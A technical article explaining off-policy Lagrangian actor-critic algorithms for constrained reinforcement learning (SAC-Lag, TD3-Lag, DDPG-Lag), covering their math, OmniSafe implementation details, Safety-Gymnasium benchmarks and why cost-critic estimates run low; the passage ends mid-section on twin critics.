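# Off-policy Lagrangian actor-critics: constrained versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG

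## Constrained reinforcement learning and the SAC, TD3 and DDPG algorithms

Off-policy Lagrangian actor-critics are reinforcement learning algorithms that train an agent to maximize reward while keeping some cost under a limit. Each one extends a standard algorithm, either soft actor-critic (SAC), twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) or deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), with a network that predicts future cost and a learned weight on that cost, the Lagrange multiplier. The basic versions are called SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag. "Off-policy" means that the algorithm learns from a store of past experience, mostly gathered by earlier versions of the agent. Reusing experience is the main advantage of these methods, because every new step on a physical robot or in traffic takes time and may do damage, but it also causes much of their trouble.

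### Rewards, costs and the limit

In a simple example of reinforcement learning, a small wheeled robot has to drive to a series of goal points on a floor with hazard patches. At every time step it reads its sensors (the state, s) and sets its motors (the action, a). Its policy, π, gives either a single action for each state or a probability distribution over actions. The environment then returns the next state, s′, and a reward, r, here for progress toward the goal. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards after a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At a typical value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

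The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy network (the actor) together with a network that approximates the Q-function (the critic).

Now suppose the shortest route to a goal crosses a hazard patch, and the robot's owner will put up with some contact but not much, say 25 time steps per episode of 1,000. The environment now returns a second number at each step, a cost c, which is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the formal version of this set-up. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a state space, an action space, transition probabilities, a reward function, a non-negative cost function, a discount factor and a cost limit d. With Q_r for future reward and Q_c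 for future cost, both discounted, the problem is

max over π of E[Q_r(s, a)], subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d,

where the expectation runs over the states the policy visits and the actions it picks there. Other papers vary the details. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, count discounted cost from the start of the episode and allow several costs, each with its own limit. Either way the constraint concerns an average. A robot that spends 50 steps in hazards in every second episode, and none in the others, meets a limit of 25.

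The units of d need care. The owner's 25 is an undiscounted total per episode, whereas Q_c is a discounted sum, so comparing one with the other directly would be a mistake. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use this conversion for an episode of T steps:

d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)).

The formula multiplies the allowed cost per step, d_episode/T, by the sum of the discount weights. This treats the cost as if it were spread evenly over the episode. For a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is about 2.5.

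### The Lagrangian and why alternating updates should work

The obvious shortcut is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm. But nobody knows the right multiple in advance. If it is too small the robot drives through the hazards, and if it is too large the robot may learn to stand still. The Lagrangian form turns the multiple into a variable, λ, and lets training find it:

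min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)].

The multiplier λ sets the weight of cost relative to reward. The policy update moves the policy toward the best trade-off between the two at the current λ. The multiplier update then raises λ if expected cost exceeds d and lowers it otherwise, stopping at zero.

If this alternation reaches a fixed point, that point solves the constrained problem. To show this, let J_r and J_c be the expected reward and cost values, and suppose that neither update changes the policy π* or the multiplier λ*.

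- Since λ* has stopped moving, either J_c(π*) equals d, or J_c(π*) is below d and λ* is zero. In both cases the term λ*(J_c(π*) − d) vanishes.
- Since π* has stopped moving, no policy scores higher on J_r − λ*(J_c − d).
- Any rival policy within the limit has J_c ≤ d, so the penalty term can only add to its score. Its reward is therefore no higher than its score, and its score is no higher than that of π*, which is just J_r(π*).

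So no policy that respects the limit earns more than π*.

A toy case with undiscounted episode totals shows the effect of the multiplier λ. The robot can go through the hazards, for a reward of 20 and a cost of 40, or around them, for a reward of 12 and a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 25. The hazardous route scores higher when λ is below about 0.27, and the detour scores higher when λ is above it. The best permitted behaviour is to take each route half the time, which gives an average reward of 16 and an average cost of exactly 25. If every policy update switched entirely to the higher-scoring route, the policy would alternate between the two forever as λ moved back and forth around 0.27.

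The argument also assumes that the policy update finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes standard dual gradient descent, which optimizes the policy to convergence before each gradient step on the multiplier. This is impractical in deep reinforcement learning, which instead alternates single gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier. The truncated procedure converges under convexity assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy. Wu and colleagues cite proofs that such alternating methods, known as primal-dual methods, converge to policies within the limit, but they also note that these methods are often severely unstable in practice. One reason, which Wu and colleagues demonstrate for SAC-Lag, is that a cost critic trained off-policy tends to underestimate the cost.

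### Learning from stored experience

The critic learns from the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, a′)], with a′ chosen by the policy in state s′.

Training turns the right-hand side into a target, y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), and moves Q(s, a) toward it. This is temporal-difference learning, and using one estimate in the target for another is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from a step before the episode ends, but an error in the estimate at s′ passes into the estimate at s. A cost critic learns the same way, with c in place of r.

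Bootstrapping also makes old data usable. A stored transition (s, a, r, s′) records how the environment responded to an action, and this record stays valid whichever policy chose the action. The current policy affects the target only through the next action a′, which the algorithm chooses again at each update. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) make this point for deterministic policies in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, which introduced DDPG. With a deterministic policy, the only expectation left in the Bellman equation is over the environment, so the algorithm can learn from transitions generated by a different behaviour policy.

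The replay buffer stores past transitions. In DDPG it has a fixed size and drops its oldest transitions when full, and each update draws a random minibatch from it. Consecutive steps are strongly correlated, which violates the usual assumption that training samples are independent, and random sampling breaks up this correlation. Haarnoja and colleagues keep a million transitions and draw 256 for every step the agent takes, so on average each transition is used in about 256 updates. On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) need fresh samples for nearly every update.

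The saving matters most on hardware. With SAC, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or roughly two hours of real time. A three-fingered robotic hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when it received the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO. These two times come from different papers, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

Bootstrapping from a network that is itself changing can make the estimates run away. The standard remedy is a target network, a second copy of the critic that supplies the Q in the target y and trails slowly behind the original. After each update its weights θ′ move a small fraction τ of the way toward the trained weights θ:

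θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′,

often with τ = 0.005. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the target networks, DDPG learned very poorly in many environments. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3, narrowed down the cause on a simulated one-legged hopper. With the policy held fixed, the value estimates converged at every update rate they tried, even with no target network at all. Once the policy was learning from the same critic, fast-moving targets led to divergence. The danger lies in the loop between actor and critic, and a Lagrangian method adds a further critic and a multiplier to that loop.

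### DDPG, TD3 and SAC

DDPG began as an attempt to extend deep Q-learning from Atari games to robots. Q-learning picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is easy when there are only a few actions but impractical when the actions are continuous motor torques. Even with only three settings per joint, a seven-joint arm has 3^7 = 2,187 possible actions. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore train an actor μ(s), which outputs a single action, alongside one critic, which estimates Q. They use the critic to find how to change the action slightly to raise Q, then apply the chain rule to update the actor's weights accordingly. Because the actor is deterministic, the algorithm adds random noise to its actions during data collection so that it explores.

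DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one set of hyperparameters, but it is known for being fragile. Haarnoja and colleagues call it extremely difficult to stabilise, and in their tests it made no progress on the four-legged Ant or the humanoid.

Fujimoto and colleagues trace part of the problem to overestimation. The actor searches for actions with high estimated value, and some of those estimates are high only by error. The actor moves toward the errors, bootstrapping spreads them to other states, and the critic ends up too optimistic. TD3 keeps DDPG's deterministic actor and makes three changes:

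- It trains twin critics from separate initial weights and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target. This can push estimates too low, which the paper considers the lesser evil, since the actor simply avoids actions that look bad. (For a cost critic the cautious choice is the larger estimate.)
- It updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error can shrink before the actor acts on it.
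- It smooths the target by adding clipped random noise to the next action, which stops the actor from exploiting a narrow spike in the critic's estimates.

Removing the twin critics had the largest effect in the ablations. On Ant, it cut the average return from 4,185 to 850, while removing the delay or the smoothing left it at 3,754 and 4,155, respectively. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, removing the twin critics made little difference (9,793 without them, 9,533 with them). Recent work still builds on both TD3 and DDPG. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, builds on TD3 and lists a 2024 successor, TD7, and *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) changes how DDPG uses its replay buffer.

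SAC takes over the twin critics but makes the actor random. The network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, the algorithm samples an action from it, and a squashing function keeps the action within its bounds. The agent earns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, so that it aims to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as it can. The bonus enters the critic's target,

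y = r + γ[min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)],

and the actor maximises E[min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a|s)]. Exploration comes from the policy itself, with no added noise. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues switch to the mean action.

The weight α is the temperature, and it was the awkward part of the original SAC. A good value depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks and also changes as the policy improves. The 2018 revision gets rid of the manual setting by asking for the highest return subject to a minimum average entropy H̄. Working backward from the last time step, the paper shows that each constrained step has a dual form, in which α is the multiplier on the entropy constraint. In practice the algorithm learns one α by gradient descent on

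J(α) = E[−α log π(a|s) − αH̄].

The slope of this loss is the policy's current entropy minus the target, so α falls when the policy is more random than required and rises when it is less random. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for HalfCheetah (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative).

SAC adjusts α by the same mechanism as the safety multiplier λ, with the constraint "entropy at least H̄" in place of "cost at most d". The convexity assumptions fail here too, as Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that single-step updates worked anyway. This gives some, though limited, reason to hope that such updates will also work for λ. SAC can compute the entropy of its current policy directly from the network, whereas the expected cost depends on everything that happens later in the episode and has to come from a critic or from measurement.

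Published rankings of the three algorithms depend a good deal on which versions were tested. On the Ant task, Fujimoto and colleagues measured a maximum average return of 4,372 for TD3 and 655 for the SAC code then available. In its developers' own tests, the revised SAC matched the other methods, including TD3, on easier tasks and beat them by a wide margin on harder ones.

### The benchmark tasks

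Most experiments with the constrained versions use two families of simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a Peking University suite that continues OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym because the physics interface it relied on stopped receiving updates after 2021, and they added robots and tasks.

In the velocity tasks, a legged robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeds a set speed. Li and colleagues list thresholds of 0.74 for the hopper, 2.34 for the two-legged walker, 2.62 for Ant and 1.41 for the humanoid. The threshold applies to forward speed for the hopper and the walker, and to speed in any direction for the other two. The undiscounted cost is customarily limited to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so the robot may exceed the threshold on 2.5% of its steps. Reward and cost conflict directly in these tasks. In tests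 by Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO on Ant incurred about 38 times the permitted cost, so it exceeded the threshold on nearly every step. The Lagrangian version of PPO earned 54% as much reward and incurred less than a quarter of the permitted cost.

The navigation tasks resemble the wheeled-robot example above. A simple Point robot, or a Car with two independently driven wheels, senses its surroundings by simulated lidar and has to reach a goal, press the correct button among several or push a box to a target. The obstacles are hazards (patches of floor it should not enter), fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by following a circular path that crosses forbidden boundaries. Task names combine the robot, task and difficulty level, so SafetyPointGoal2 is the Point robot on the Goal task at the hardest level.

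*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) rates the velocity tasks as easier because they have no obstacles or random elements, and the results of Ji and colleagues are consistent with this. On the Car robot's first-level button task, the Lagrangian version of PPO stayed within the limit but earned 1% of the unconstrained reward. On the Point robot's first-level goal task, it earned 47% and still exceeded the limit by half.

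Papers differ in how they count cost, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the Goal task's cost as proportional to how deep the robot is in a hazard, and the Circle task's as one unit per wall contact. According to Li and colleagues, the experiments of Wu and colleagues on velocity tasks used the robot's actual speed as the cost, which gives the critic a signal on every step, whereas the 0/1 cost is mostly zero. Li and colleagues give the cost limit for velocity tasks as 5 in their main text and 25 in their appendix. For navigation, they follow earlier off-policy work in making each simulation step 2.5 times longer, with episodes of 400 steps and a limit of 10. This limit again allows a cost of one unit on 2.5% of steps, but with their discount factor of 0.975 the discounted limit is about 1.0, compared with 2.5 for the velocity tasks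 with a limit of 25.

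## Adding a cost term and a multiplier to the actor update

The constrained versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG differ from the originals mainly in the actor update, which subtracts λQ_c from the quantity the actor maximises. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements all three, and its code is short enough to follow line by line. The code departs from the library's documentation in several places, which matters when comparing published results.

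### One training iteration of SAC-Lag

OmniSafe alternates between collecting a few steps of experience and updating the networks. One round of SAC-Lag goes as follows.

1. The actor samples an action a in state s, and the environment returns the next state s′, a reward r and a cost c. For a set number of steps at the start of training, the library picks random actions instead.
2. The replay buffer stores all five items, with a flag that marks whether the episode terminated there. The algorithm then draws a minibatch.
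3. Both reward critics move toward SAC's usual target, which includes the entropy bonus and uses a next action sampled afresh from the current policy.
4. The cost critic moves toward c + γQ_c′(s′, ā′), where Q_c′ is its target network and ā′ is the current policy's mean action in s′, not a random sample. The library has only one cost critic, and the cost target contains no entropy term.
5. The actor takes a gradient step on the loss given below.
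6. The temperature α takes a gradient step toward the target entropy, and the target networks move slightly toward the trained ones.
7. The multiplier moves to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is its learning rate, J_c is the recent average cost per episode and d is the undiscounted limit per episode. (Other implementations use the cost critic's estimate in place of J_c.)

Steps 2 to 6 can repeat several times before the multiplier moves. The actor loss in step 5, before a rescaling described further on, is

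L = E[α log π(a|s) − min(Q_r1(s, a), Q_r2(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a)],

with s drawn from the buffer and a sampled from the current policy. Without the last term this is ordinary SAC.

The actor loss omits the cost limit d. The Lagrangian penalty is λ(Q_c − d), but λd does not depend on the policy, so it has no effect on the gradient. The limit affects the actor only through the size of λ.

SAC computes each action from the state and a separate draw of random noise, so the chain rule can carry gradients from the critics through the action to the actor's weights. The actor's update therefore depends on the slope of Q_c, which is how much the predicted cost would change if the action changed slightly. If the cost critic were too low by the same amount for every action, the update would stay the same. An error that varies across actions would change the update, and λ multiplies its effect.

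The loss also averages over states from the whole buffer, many of which the current policy no longer visits. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) write that the resulting bias is often manageable, and that the agent in effect learns a more general policy that covers every situation it has met during training.

### A worked example with one state

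The interplay of actor and multiplier is easiest to see in a problem with one state and one step, where the discounted and undiscounted cost are the same. The agent picks a number a between 0 and 2, which could be the speed of a robot. Suppose that both critics are exact:

Q_r(a) = 4a − a², Q_c(a) = a², d = 0.25.

Reward rises until a = 2, where reward and cost are both 4. That cost is 16 times the limit, which allows a up to 0.5. Reward is still rising at a = 0.5, so that is the best permitted action, with a reward of 1.75.

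The actor knows nothing about the limit. It maximises Q_r − λQ_c = 4a − (1 + λ)a². The slope of this score is 4 − 2(1 + λ)a, which is zero at

a = 2/(1 + λ).

The cost of that action is 4/(1 + λ)², and it equals 0.25 when λ = 3.

| λ | Actor's choice of a | Reward | Cost | Next move of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | up |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | up |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | none |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | down |

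The final value of λ is the reward the agent would gain per unit of extra cost allowed. If λ is 3, raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best reward by about 0.03. A very large λ at the end of training suggests that meeting the limit greatly reduces the reward the agent can earn, provided the critics are accurate.

This agent can vary its action continuously, so it can meet its limit exactly without mixing two behaviours, as the two-route robot had to. If λ changes slowly enough for the actor to keep up, the action settles at a = 0.5 and the multiplier at λ = 3.

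### Rescaling the loss and delaying the multiplier

The code for SAC-Lag divides the whole actor loss by 1 + λ, which makes the actor's gradient a weighted average. The reward and entropy terms together get a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and the cost term gets λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 3, these weights are 0.25 and 0.75. However large λ becomes, the combined gradient cannot be larger than the larger of the two gradients it averages.

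In the one-state example, suppose the actor updates a by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.3. At λ = 0, each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to the best action. At λ = 3, the same step size is too large without the division. Starting from a = 1, the action overshoots to 0 (the edge of its range), then alternates between 1.2 and 0 forever. With the division, it goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.58 and 0.53, and each step removes 60% of the remaining distance, whatever the value of λ.

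The division changes neither the best action for a given λ nor the balance between reward and cost. At λ = 99, the reward gradient has 1% of the total weight with or without it. The division also matters less with Adam, an optimizer that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, because a constant factor mostly cancels out. With Adam, it helps mainly when λ changes faster than the optimizer's running averages can follow.

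A second library, FSRL, applies the same rescaling by default. With several constraints, it divides by one plus the sum of the multipliers. Its code cites the 2020 paper that introduced PID multipliers as the source of the rescaling. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms*, the documentation page for these methods, includes the factor 1/(1 + λ) for the on-policy PPO version but omits it from the formulas for SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag. The page also omits the entropy term for SAC-Lag. A SAC-Lag implementation based on that page would therefore lack the entropy term and have larger actor gradients than the library's version.

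OmniSafe also holds λ at its initial value for a set number of warm-up epochs. If that value is small, the agent learns almost as it would under ordinary SAC during this period. The critics have time to become useful before the penalty depends on them, and the buffer fills with high-cost transitions for the cost critic to learn from. However, the agent incurs a high constraint cost early in training.

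Choosing the starting value and learning rate for λ involves a similar trade-off. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that the agent may earn little reward if either is large, and may violate the constraint otherwise. Markowitz and colleagues likewise suggest raising both for faster convergence to the cost target, or lowering both to allow more early exploration and possibly a higher final reward.

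Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) use the opposite order in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*. They apply a multiplier to both DDPG and SAC, but the agent learns to satisfy the constraint before it learns the performance objective, such as low fuel use. Their constraints are tasks with deadlines, for example entering each of two regions within every few time steps. An agent that pursues performance from the start rarely meets such a constraint, so it collects few examples of meeting it. By contrast, an agent in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks can usually avoid hazards by hardly moving, so pre-training on the constraint alone would probably teach it little else.

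### The TD3 and DDPG versions

TD3 and DDPG have deterministic actors, so the entropy term disappears and the actor's own output μ(s) replaces the sampled action. The loss for TD3-Lag is

L = E[−Q_r1(s, μ(s)) + λQ_c(s, μ(s))],

and DDPG-Lag has the same loss with its single reward critic Q_r in place of Q_r1. The code divides both by 1 + λ and applies the same warm-up and multiplier update as in SAC-Lag.

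For both TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag, the documentation describes the reward value as the smaller of two critics' outputs, which does not match the code. OmniSafe's TD3-Lag uses only the first critic in the actor loss, as the original TD3 does, and keeps the minimum for the critics' targets. OmniSafe builds DDPG-Lag on a DDPG class that has only one reward critic. Both descriptions match the SAC-Lag text word for word, so they were probably copied from it.

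The base algorithms also differ in how they pick the next action for the critics' targets. According to OpenAI's tutorial page *Soft Actor-Critic*, TD3 takes the next action from a slowly updated copy of the actor and adds noise to it, whereas SAC samples from its current policy and needs no extra noise. This table shows what the three constrained versions do in OmniSafe.

| | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | DDPG-Lag |
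|---|---|---|---|
| Reward critics | two | two | one |
| Next action in the reward target | sampled from the current policy | trailing actor's action plus clipped noise | current actor's action |
| Reward value in the actor loss | smaller of two | first critic | only critic |
| Entropy term | in the reward target and actor loss | none | none |
| Cost critics | one | one | one |
| Next action in the cost target | current policy's mean action | current actor's action | current actor's action |

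TD3's and SAC's improvements to the reward side were not carried over to the cost side, as the last two rows show. OmniSafe fixes the number of cost critics at one, and all three algorithms use DDPG's cost update unchanged. In OmniSafe's TD3, the twin critics and smoothing noise apply only to the reward estimate. The actor update favors actions with a low Q_c, so the actor can exploit errors in the cost critic much as DDPG's actor exploits errors in its reward critic.

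For SAC, the inherited update also changes what the cost critic measures. The agent samples its actions while collecting data, but OmniSafe trains the cost critic as if every later action will be the policy's mean. For example, if a robot's mean path runs just outside a hazard but random variation often carries it inside, the critic will predict too little cost for the policy that collects the data. Its prediction better fits the mean-action policy that SAC normally uses for evaluation. In the mathematical descriptions of SAC-Lag, the next action is instead sampled for both the reward and cost targets.

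### From a limit at each step to a limit on the total

An early robotics application of the method came from Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. They trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, to walk without a person standing by to reset it. Falls could damage the motors, and they wasted time as well: getting the robot up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode. So Ha and colleagues added a constraint on the tilt of its body,

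f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|),

and required the expected value of f to be at least zero at every time step. Here f is a safety margin, so higher is better. A second critic S learned the future sum of f, and the actor minimised −Q_r − λS. Setting c = −f gives the cost form used above, except that this cost can be negative. Since SAC already has a multiplier α for its entropy constraint, their algorithm adjusts two multipliers at once, both by dual gradient descent.

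A limit that applies at every step strictly requires a separate multiplier for each step. Ha and colleagues used one λ per walking task and updated it from the average of f over states in the buffer. In practice, their method controls an average, so a long period upright can offset a brief lurch past the limit.

In simulation, over five random seeds, SAC without a constraint fell more than 100 times during training, and the constrained version, with its learned multiplier, fell about 40 times. SAC with the best fixed penalty weight, 1.0, fell somewhat less often than the constrained version, while a weight of 100 was excessive. But finding the best fixed weight takes repeated training runs, and a real robot falls during each one. On the physical Minitaur, the full system learned to walk forward and backward on flat ground in an hour and a half. Two of its three runs needed no manual resets,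 partly because a scheduler chose the walking direction that led back to the middle of the training area.

Most later work limits the total cost instead. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) trace the method, which they call SAC-λ, to Ha and colleagues, and note that it extends easily from a limit at each step to a limit on the expected discounted total. The cost critic then estimates the constrained quantity itself. This constraint is looser, since the agent may take a few unsafe actions in an episode as long as the expected total stays within the limit. Yang and colleagues also point out that the method only arrives at a safe policy at the end of training and may be unsafe before then.

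It is unclear which work came first. Yang and colleagues mention in a footnote that safety-starter-agents, the code OpenAI released with Safety Gym, contains a similar approach. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* attributes SAC-Lag to a 2019 preprint, which fits the date of Safety Gym and would put SAC-Lag slightly before the Minitaur paper.

The formulation has hardly changed since. In 2026, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* still starts from the same Lagrangian, with SAC's entropy bonus added to the reward. Implementations differ more. Yang and colleagues keep both multipliers positive by computing each as log(1 + e^x), where x is unrestricted, whereas OmniSafe updates λ with a gradient step and then sets any negative value to zero. OmniSafe also accepts an upper bound on λ.

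### Separate critics or one combined critic

All of these versions train one set of critics for reward and another for cost. A simpler design would train a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc and leave the actor update of SAC or TD3 unchanged. For a fixed policy and a fixed λ, the two designs agree because values are sums, so the value of r − λc is Q_r − λQ_c.

Combined and separate critics behave differently once λ changes. If λ rises by 1, the correct combined value of every state and action drops by that pair's Q_c, so the combined critic's estimates are off by that amount. Bootstrapping corrects this error slowly. Even in an ideal case, with a table of values in place of a network and a cost that is similar across states, each full sweep of updates only multiplies the error by γ. At γ = 0.99 it takes 69 sweeps to halve the error, and by then λ will have changed again. With separate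 critics, λ does not enter either target. The actor combines the two estimates using the current λ, so a change in λ takes effect at the next actor update. Markowitz and colleagues give this as their reason for training separate networks.

In the one-state example, suppose λ jumps from 1 to 3. An actor with separate critics moves directly toward a = 0.5. An actor whose combined critic still holds the values for λ = 1 stays at a = 1, where the cost is four times the limit. The violation continues while the critic catches up, so the multiplier keeps rising and overshoots 3.

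The combined critic needs fewer networks, and twin critics give a conservative estimate of the quantity the actor maximises. With separate critics, the actor's score contains the reward critic's error plus λ times the cost critic's error, so at λ = 50 an error of 0.1 in predicted cost counts as much as an error of 5 in predicted reward. If the cost weight never changes, the case for separate critics is much weaker.

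### How SAC and TD3 cope with a heavy cost weight

The Lagrangian argument assumes that the actor can find a good policy for the current value of λ. Markowitz and colleagues tested something close to this by training SAC and TD3 in Safety Gym with a fixed cost weight, so that each contact with an obstacle added a fixed negative reward. They ran each of 24 combinations of robot, obstacles, task and penalty five times. Both algorithms usually collected reward well only when the penalty was close to zero. In a separate comparison of two penalty levels, both performed worse at the higher one.

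Markowitz and colleagues blame errors in the value estimates, which affect the competing terms unequally. Off-policy agents tend to rely too heavily on their earliest experience, and an inexperienced agent learns some parts of the task sooner than others. If it learns to avoid obstacles before it learns to reach goals, it may remain cautious and never learn to reach them. Their measurements fit this account. SAC and TD3 prioritized cost more than the authors' own algorithm did. Their critics made large errors on transitions held out from training, and they underestimated the true values in every environment with the Point and Car robots.

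One remedy is to periodically reset the actor and critics to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. The new networks learn from all the stored data at once, so they depend less on the earliest data. Markowitz and colleagues found that resets reduced the critics' errors and in many cases allowed SAC and TD3 to learn where they had otherwise failed, but performance often still fell short of their own algorithm's. Each reset also puts an untrained policy back in control of the robot, which they concede may be inappropriate where the total cost during training matters.

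SAC and TD3 update the actor along the Q-network's gradient, which leads it toward any action the network overrates. An alternative called OPAC2 only compares sampled actions, making those with above-average estimated value more likely and the others less likely. OPAC2 consistently beat SAC and TD3 on the tasks with penalties. On ten control tasks without competing rewards and costs, its overall score was lower than SAC's and about level with TD3's, so its advantage seems specific to problems where reward and cost conflict.

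The results were milder when Markowitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a learned multiplier and gave every method separate critics for reward and cost. They set the target at half the cost incurred by an on-policy agent that ignored safety. Every method reached it, including SAC and TD3, though OPAC2 earned the most reward in every environment. Reward typically rose quickly while λ was small, dipped as λ grew, and recovered once λ settled. Starting with a light penalty may have helped, because the agent could learn to reach goals before the cost term became heavy. The experiments can't separate this effect from that of the separate critics, because the researchers made both changes at once. If heavy weights do stop SAC from learning, a multiplier that climbs too high early in training could do lasting harm, because the buffer would fill with experience from an agent that barely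 moves.

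## Training the cost critic from replayed data, and why its estimates run low

An error in the cost critic can make the policy violate the constraint even if the rest of the algorithm works correctly. If the estimates are too low, the actor takes actions that cost more than predicted, and a multiplier updated from those estimates stops rising too early. Three research groups have compared cost critics' estimates with the actual costs, and all three found that the estimates were too low for at least part of training. This is partly due to how the critic learns and partly due to how the actor uses it.

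### The cost critic's target

For each stored transition, the cost critic moves Q_c(s, a) toward the target

y_c = c + γQ_c′(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy in state s′,

where Q_c′ is the critic's target network. The second term is only an estimate, and often for an action that the agent never took in s′, because an older policy chose the action in the stored episode.

At the end of an episode there is no next action, so the target is c alone. Implementations differ on whether a time limit counts as an end. If cost arrives at a steady rate, episodes last 1,000 steps and the robot cannot observe the time, dropping the target's second term at the time limit lowers the critic's estimates by about 9% at γ = 0.99, compared with treating the task as endless. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), which re-implements the algorithm of Wu and colleagues as a baseline, drops the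 term at time limits on five tasks and keeps it on two.

### Selection and bootstrapping

Even if a cost critic's errors average zero, its estimates run low for the actions an actor chooses because their estimated cost is low. Suppose that two actions in the same state both have a true future cost of 1, and that each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. If the actor picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.8 in three cases out of four and 1.2 only when both errors are upward. It therefore averages 0.9, below the true cost of 1. Wu and colleagues give the general result that if the errors average zero, the expected minimum of the estimates is no higher than the minimum of the true values.

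The actor in a Lagrangian method does not minimise cost alone. It maximises Q_r − λQ_c, so it favours actions whose reward estimate is too high and whose cost estimate is too low, and λ sets the balance between the two. An idealised calculation shows how the balance shifts. Let ten actions have the same true reward and the same true cost, and let the errors in both estimates be independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest score then has these average errors:

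| λ | Error in its reward estimate | Error in its cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 10 | +0.02 | −0.15 |

When λ = 0, the cost estimate does not affect the choice of action and stays unbiased. As λ rises, the bias shifts from the reward estimates to the cost estimates, so the cost estimates are least reliable when the penalty is heavy. A real actor takes small gradient steps instead of picking from a list of actions, so the effect builds up over many updates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an argument from the TD3 paper to cover such steps.

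Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because the chosen action a′ enters the target for the step before it. Suppose that selection lowers the next-step estimate by b in every target. The critic's overall error e then satisfies e = γ(e − b), which gives

e = −γb/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 99 times b, so a selection error of 0.01 grows to almost 1, which is 40% of the discounted limit of 2.5 in the velocity tasks. In practice the shift varies between states, and fresh data removes some of it, because when the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the agent tends to take that action, incur the cost and record it.

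A large replay buffer slows this correction. In a full buffer of a million transitions, the latest 1,000-step episode makes up 0.1% of the data, so a minibatch of 256 contains one of its transitions about once every four updates. Until the agent has repeated the mistake many times, older data dominates the critic's training.

Selection bias grows with the size of the errors, and doubling the standard deviation in the calculation above would double every bias in the table. Errors tend to be largest where the buffer holds few similar actions and the network has to extrapolate. Off-policy training constantly requires such extrapolation because a′ comes from the current policy and the data from earlier ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the more severe underestimation in off-policy methods to this mismatch, known as distribution shift.

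However, the bias can also arise without a replay buffer. Gao and colleagues measured it in constrained policy optimization (CPO) and in a method with a PID multiplier, both of which normally learn on-policy. They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes to find its true discounted cost, and the critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low across the environments tested. Neither group directly compared on-policy and off-policy methods, so it is unclear how much of the error in SAC-Lag comes from replay.

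### Minimum or maximum over twin critics

The same process makes the reward critic's estimates too high, so SAC and TD3 use the smaller of two critics' estimates in the target.

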